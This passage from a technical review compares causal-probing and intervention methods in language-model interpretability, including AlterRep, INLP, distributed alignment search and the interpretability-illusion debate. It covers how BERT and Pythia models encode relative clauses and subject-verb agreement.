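Swapping has the advantage of inserting an activation the network really produces, but swapping the whole activation also transfers every other feature it encodes. To test clause boundaries this way, an experimenter might take the masked verb's representation from "The skater that the officers ___ is happy", where the verb is inside the relative clause, and insert it into "The skater the officers love ___ happy". The inserted representation would encode clause membership, but very possibly also a plural subject and the expectation of a verb like *love*. If BERT then preferred *are*, the experimenter could not tell which of these was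 responsible. AlterRep changes eight directions and leaves the other 760 alone, so it is better suited to isolating one feature, provided the eight directions encode that feature.

The AlterRep preprint appeared in May 2021 and Geiger and colleagues' preprint in June. Neither cites the other, though the June preprint lists amnesic probing among the few general methods that intervene inside a model.

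*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats deletion as a special case of causal abstraction. It uses a causal model with three variables: the input, the output, and a switch that is normally 0 and becomes 1 when the experimenter erases the feature. Setting the switch to 1 causes some specified failure, such as bad captions for pictures of dogs after "dog" is erased, and leaves the output otherwise unchanged. This causal model has no variable for the feature's own value, so deletion can show whether a network uses a feature but not how. AlterRep comes closer to showing how, because its two edits correspond to a variable with the values "inside" and "outside", and grammar determines which noun the verb should match in each case.

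The same paper notes that a linear probe's directions can define where to swap activations. One could keep INLP's eight directions and, instead of flipping and enlarging the components along them, copy those components from a sentence whose verb really is inside a clause. The paper's main objection to methods that push activations in a chosen direction is that they may produce states no input causes, and so show how to control a network without showing how it works. Copying the components would address this objection.

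### The dispute over partial swaps

Researchers who swap only part of an activation often use training to choose which part. Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and others, learns a rotation of the representation space so that swaps along a few of the new axes give the outputs that the causal model predicts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warn in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a swap can produce the predicted output by activating a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs. The pathway is triggered by a part of the representation that normally has no effect on the output. They call this an interpretability illusion.

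Their toy example is a network with three hidden units whose output equals its input. The first unit copies the input but has an output weight of 0. The second is always 0 but has a weight of 2. The third copies the input and has a weight of 1, so it alone produces the output. On an input of 1 the units are (1, 0, 1), and on an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Suppose we swap from the second run into the first along the direction that weights the first two units equally. The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. This matches the second run's output, so the swap appears to work perfectly, although it did not change the third unit, the only one that affects the output on real inputs.

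Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the test for such cases. The test removes the part of the chosen direction that the next layer's weights cancel out, repeats the swap with the remainder, and counts a large loss of effect as a sign of illusion. Wu's team applied it to the third unit, which both sides accept as the correct answer. The full swap gives an output of 5, but swapping only the remainder gives 1.8, which achieves a fifth of the intended change, so the test counts the correct answer as an illusion too. They argue that the geometry behind this is common and harmless, and that "illusion" is the wrong word for it.

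Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from real models weak. In GPT-2, the directions that Makelov and colleagues found in one type of layer produced the predicted answer in at most 4.2% of swaps, on a task that the model gets right 91.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure, rather than the discovery of a misleading one.

The reply shows that the test produces false positives, but the first swap still misrepresents how the network handles ordinary inputs. The two sides differ little in practice. Makelov's team say that partial swaps remain usable with additional evidence, and Geiger, one of the reply's authors, is also an author on the 2024 conference version of the team's paper. AlterRep and amnesic probing are less prone to this particular problem because INLP chooses directions that predict a label, not directions that change the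 output. In the toy network, a linear probe would give no weight to the second unit because that unit never varies.

### How flexible the map may be

A rotation is a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens to causal abstraction if researchers allow any reversible map between a network's activations and a causal model's variables. They prove that a perfect alignment then exists between any network and any algorithm for the task, under five assumptions:

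- the possible inputs are countable;
- different inputs give different activations in every layer;
- every layer has activations that lead to each possible output;
- the network is large enough to accommodate the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, if each input has a unique activation, a flexible enough map can compute from that activation whatever the algorithm would have computed, then produce an activation that leads to the required output. The map does the computation, much as a powerful probe can learn a control task by itself.

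Their experiments go further than the theorem by including networks that cannot do the task, which was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The team trained non-linear maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With these maps, randomly initialised models reached 100% interchange accuracy, meaning every swap gave the output the algorithm predicted. Linear maps came close to that only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own during its training.

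The non-linear maps failed when the test sentences used names absent from the maps' training data. This suggests that the maps had memorised their training data and that maps should be tested on new material. The objection does not apply to the original 2021 swaps, which exchange whole activations and train no map.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but draw a milder conclusion. On their account, whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps one allows, and the definition doesn't require linear maps. If all maps count, nearly every network implements every algorithm that solves its task. They accept this because each such map would in principle let someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they argue that not every true claim of this kind is explanatory. A good explanation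 should predict what the system will do with untried inputs, and a map unrelated to how the network works is unlikely to support such predictions.

The assumption of linearity then has to be justified by results. In its favour, later parts of a network can easily read linearly encoded information, and the three philosophers know of no causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a large pretrained language model. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do develop non-linear encodings, and the philosophers expect the right restriction to vary with the system and the task. The results support AlterRep's use of linear directions reasonably well, since their effect carried over to a separate dataset and, in part, to types of relative clause that the probes had not been trained on.

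## How later studies cited, reused and tested AlterRep

In their 2023 study of verb conjugation, Hao and Linzen used AlterRep's approach and its sentences but edited a different feature, whether the subject is singular or plural. They ran INLP on 4,000 of BERT-base's representations of main subjects, half singular and half plural, and repeated the experiment five times with fresh samples. They counted how often BERT gave the correct verb (*is* or *are*) a higher probability than the incorrect one.

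In the notation used above for AlterRep, their edit is

**h̃** = **h** − α Σ *c*ᵢ**w**ᵢ

so each component *c*ᵢ becomes (1 − α)*c*ᵢ. An α of 1 deletes the feature, as amnesic probing does, and an α of 2 gives its mirror image. Their main results use an α of 5, which turns *c*ᵢ into −4*c*ᵢ. AlterRep does the same to any component it reverses when its own α is 4.

The two edits differ when the probes classify a word differently. AlterRep gives every component the same sign, whereas Hao and Linzen's formula reverses each component's sign. Components of −1.5 and 0.5 become 6 and 2 under AlterRep's "inside" edit, but 6 and −2 under Hao and Linzen's formula.

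Before any edit, BERT chose the correct verb 91.7% of the time. When Hao and Linzen edited every position in layer 8, it chose the wrong verb 84.6% of the time. When they edited only the subject's position in that layer, BERT was still right 57.5% of the time.

The difference comes partly from sentences that mark the subject's number twice. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb *admires* also shows that *author* is singular. Editing BERT's representation of the subject alone had no effect on such sentences, and neither did editing those of the subject and *admires* together, so BERT had evidently spread the information to other positions as well. In sentences like "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only the subject carries the number, and editing its representation in any layer up to the sixth brought accuracy close to zero.

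Hao and Linzen also checked for side effects by editing words other than nouns and verbs. They measured BERT's perplexity on those words, which is higher when a model predicts them worse. Editing along the number directions did not change it, but editing along eight random directions multiplied it by 52.8. Random edits had seemed almost harmless in AlterRep's BERT-base experiment, but that experiment edited one word and measured only the balance between *is* and *are*, so it could have missed a lot of damage to BERT's other predictions.

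### Influence or control

Hao and Linzen conclude that a linear encoding of subject number determines BERT's choice of verb form. They take AlterRep's smaller effects to mean that the encoding it altered only influences this choice, which would depend mostly on other representations, possibly non-linear ones.

The comparison is less direct than it sounds, because AlterRep edited one position, while the 84.6% figure comes from editing all of them. Hao and Linzen put AlterRep's largest effect at no more than 35 percentage points, and their edit of the subject alone in layer 8 lowered accuracy by 34 points. By their standard, accuracy near 50% shows that an edit has erased grammatical number rather than reversed it.

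Editing one position is sometimes enough, though, so the number of positions can't be the whole explanation. When they trained the probes on the main verb's position instead of the subject's, editing only the main verb's position in layer 12 cut accuracy to 7.6%.

The more important difference is the feature being edited. A verb's number almost determines the choice between *is* and *are*. Clause membership matters only indirectly, by helping to determine which noun the verb should match, and in three of AlterRep's five clause types both candidate nouns have the same number. Even a perfect reversal of clause membership might therefore change far fewer verbs than a reversal of number. AlterRep's modest effect shows that its edit did not control the verb, but it is weak evidence that BERT stores the rest of its information about clauses non-linearly.

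### Measuring completeness and selectivity

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby and colleagues tested AlterRep and five other methods on BERT's representation of a masked verb, again targeting the subject's number. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", a successful edit should make BERT treat the subject as plural without changing its information about *keys*.

To check this, the team trained validation probes, separate classifiers that take no part in the edits. They trained the validation probes and the editing probes on different sets of Wikipedia sentences. In the validation set, they also made the subject's number statistically independent of the nearest noun's number, so that a probe for one could not succeed by detecting the other. They left the two correlated in the editing probes' training data because researchers often can't remove this correlation in practice.

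For a reversal, completeness is the average probability that the validation probe gives to the intended value. If the edit is meant to produce a plural and the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. For a removal, completeness is 1 when the probe gives singular and plural equal probability, which is the target, and falls to 0 as the probe becomes certain of either.

Intervention selectivity measures how little the prediction for the nearest noun's number changes, relative to the largest change possible. If the probability that *keys* is plural falls from 0.90 to 0.63, the change is 0.27 out of a possible 0.90, so selectivity is 0.70. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either one is low. For AlterRep in the last layer it is

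2 × 1.00 × 0.716 / (1.00 + 0.716) = 0.83

The table gives last-layer results, with each method at the strength that maximised its reliability.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Intervention selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear reversal | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Gradient-based reversal | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Gradient-based reversal | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
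| PGD | Gradient-based reversal | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The gradient-based methods train a non-linear probe, then adjust the representation within a fixed limit until the probe predicts the intended value. RLACE searches for a small set of directions whose removal leaves a linear classifier with as little information as possible.

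AlterRep also changed BERT's behaviour the most. Before the edit, BERT chose the correct verb form 98.62% of the time, and at most edit strengths AlterRep reversed nearly all of these choices. The method can therefore control which verb form BERT chooses when it edits number at the verb's position. This supports the view that its modest effect on relative clauses came largely from the feature rather than the method.

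AlterRep reached its best score at an α of 0.1, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues used 4. Stronger edits generally lowered selectivity, so a reliability of 0.83 may not hold for the original experiment. The two α values may also be on slightly different scales, because the formula for AlterRep in the appendix by Canby and colleagues multiplies each component by **h** where the original has **w**. This is probably a misprint.

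### What the layer results imply

AlterRep was the most reliable method only in layers 10 to 12. All three gradient-based methods scored higher in layers 1 to 9, which include the layers where AlterRep affected agreement after relative clauses. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number less linearly in its early and middle layers, since only the last layer has to encode information in a form that a simple output stage can use.

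This ranking does not overturn AlterRep's finding for layers 5 to 8, because it concerns subject number, and BERT could encode clause membership in a different form in the same layers. A lower rank also does not show whether AlterRep's edits were incomplete, unselective or both. Incomplete edits would make AlterRep underestimate how much BERT uses clause boundaries. Unselective edits could produce the predicted errors by disturbing something else, such as BERT's information about the nearest noun.

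A direct test would be to train validation probes for clause membership, each noun's number and whether the nearest noun is the subject, then apply AlterRep's original edit in layers 5 to 8. The study's reliability scores cover only one kind of relevant damage, damage to the nearest noun's number, and only for edits aimed at the subject's number.

### Using probes to judge probes

It is odd to judge an edit with another probe if a probe's accuracy doesn't show what a model uses. The validation probe might also share the editing probe's mistakes, though using separate training data and removing the correlation between the two nouns make this less likely. The main scores also come from non-linear validation probes, which can detect traces that a linear edit leaves behind. With linear validation probes, the methods ranked in the same order in each layer, but AlterRep's selectivity was lower.

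None of this shows that BERT uses the edited representation as the validation probe does. BERT's behaviour provides better evidence, since more reliable edits usually changed more of its verb predictions across methods and strengths. Canby and colleagues report this relationship only for the last layer and attribute it largely to completeness. It therefore supports the completeness scores more than the selectivity scores, and doesn't support either very strongly in the middle layers.

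The objection applies most strongly to removal, because the validation probes were trained only on unedited representations, and a representation with no number is unlike any of those. INLP's completeness of 0.33 means that, on average, the probes still gave either singular or plural a probability of about 83%. This could be because number information survived, or because the probes respond arbitrarily to unfamiliar input. Canby and colleagues accept that unfamiliarity may explain the low scores, but regard it as a fault of removal itself. They point out that one can imagine "boys" in place of "boy", but that English has no noun without a number.

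### Does the critique of removal extend to AlterRep?

Kumar and colleagues proved in 2022 that a probe can rely on a correlated feature even when the task doesn't require it. They then examined what happens when INLP removes the direction such a probe finds.

Suppose a representation has just two numbers, one for profession and one for gender, and a classifier predicts profession from the sign of the first. A gender probe should learn the direction (0, 1), but it learns (0.6, 0.8) because the two features are correlated. For a person represented as (0.5, 2), the component along the probe's direction is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.9, and removing it leaves (−0.64, 0.48). The first number has changed sign, so the classifier now predicts the wrong profession, even though it never used gender.

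Their experiments show the same problem in trained models. They trained classifiers on data in which a given concept never varied, so the classifiers did not use it. They then froze the classifiers and applied INLP to the representations, using data in which concept and task were correlated. One classifier detected contradictions between sentences, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as *nobody*. INLP eventually reduced this classifier to guessing at every level of correlation they tested, but not when concept and task were uncorrelated. A researcher using amnesic probing would have interpreted the drop as proof that the classifier used negation.

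Stopping INLP early was not a safe remedy. In an artificial task where the concept being removed was sentence length, the classifier became more sensitive to length after some rounds than it had been at the start. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any method based on probes will fail in similar ways.

Canby and colleagues reply that the most serious problems mainly affect removal. They say earlier critics tested only linear removal, and only to see whether a model could learn to use the feature again. The first point is fair, but the second does not apply to Kumar and colleagues' main INLP experiments, which kept the classifier frozen. Canby and colleagues' main evidence is that INLP has a reliability score of 0.46 and AlterRep 0.83, although both use the same probes.

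That contrast comes entirely from completeness. The critique is mostly about damage to other features, which selectivity measures, and AlterRep's selectivity is slightly lower than INLP's, at 0.72 against 0.78. The two-number example suggests why reversing a feature doesn't protect the others. With an α of 4, AlterRep would move the same person from (0.5, 2) to (−5.2, −5.6), which changes the profession number five times as much as removal does. Canby and colleagues show that AlterRep changes its target far more thoroughly than INLP, but not that an inaccurate direction does less harm when AlterRep uses it.

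### Related tests on newer models

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, tested whether probe directions affect predictions in left-to-right models, using nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each of 29 grammatical tasks, they took a single direction and copied the component along it from one sentence to another, instead of using AlterRep's formula. One pair is "The author near the senators", which takes *is*, and "The authors near the senators", which takes *are*. This avoids AlterRep's enlarged components, because the copied value comes from a real sentence.

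They scored each method by the logarithm of the factor by which it changed the odds between the two continuations. They took the best position in each layer and averaged over layers. On the largest model, probe directions scored 3.42, roughly a thirtyfold change in the odds, while random directions scored 0.01. Distributed alignment search, which trains a direction specifically to change the output, scored 9.95.

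Much of that advantage came from the training itself. Arora and colleagues adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks by replacing the correct continuations with arbitrary words, *dog* for one class of sentences and *give* for the other. After they subtracted each method's effect on this control, the probe scored 3.79 and distributed alignment search scored 2.48. The subtraction raised the probe's score because copying along its direction sometimes shifted the arbitrary words the wrong way.

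These results make it more plausible that linear probes often find directions that affect a model's behavior, in larger models and for many kinds of grammar. They don't test AlterRep's specific claim that a model uses clause boundaries to choose a verb, because they concern whether a direction can transfer a contrast from one sentence to another.

*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, by Sasha Boguraev, Christopher Potts and Kyle Mahowald, is closer to AlterRep's finding that edits learned from one type of relative clause carry over to others. A filler-gap construction has a phrase, the filler, that belongs in a later empty position. In "The boy who the man liked", *who* is the object of *liked*, so a verb such as *was* can come next. "The boy and the man liked" still needs an object, such as *him*. The researchers trained a direction to transfer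 this difference within some constructions, then tested it on others, mainly in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters.

The directions transferred much better between constructions than to two control tasks, but transfer to and from relative clauses was among the weakest, even though they were the most common of the seven constructions. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that models see relative clauses often enough to develop separate processing for them. They also note that relative clauses differ grammatically from the other six because only they attach to a noun.

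This fits the mixture of shared and type-specific encoding reported in AlterRep, on a broader scale. The study does not replicate AlterRep, because it used only one kind of relative clause, with the gap in object position, and edited the expectation of a gap instead of clause membership. One of its controls was subject–verb agreement, where the paired sentences differed only in the subject's number. Weak transfer to that control shows that the directions carry little information about number, but not that changing a clause's structure would leave agreement unaffected.

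### How the literature cites it

Neither of these Pythia studies cites the AlterRep paper. Arora and colleagues cite Hao and Linzen, and Boguraev and colleagues cite Prasad's 2019 priming study, for evidence that models organise relative clauses hierarchically. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), on how language models learn filler-gap constructions, also lists Hao and Linzen among its examples of causal interventions.

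Hao and Linzen cite AlterRep as the source of their approach and sentences. Canby and colleagues treat it as the representative of linear reversal within causal probing, in which researchers use probes to edit a model's representations and then observe its behaviour. Both studies apply it to agreement in BERT. Ravfogel and colleagues had proposed going beyond agreement, for example by swapping who does an action and who undergoes it inside a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another.

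Reviews tend to introduce causal probing through amnesic probing rather than AlterRep. Davies and Khakzar do this in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), and note that most such methods assume a linear encoding. They also warn that if editing either of two features has the same effect on behaviour, researchers cannot tell from that effect which one the model relies on. AlterRep has this problem with clause membership and the preference for the nearest noun. The section on causal probing in the survey by Barez and colleagues covers INLP, amnesic probing and activation patching, but not AlterRep.
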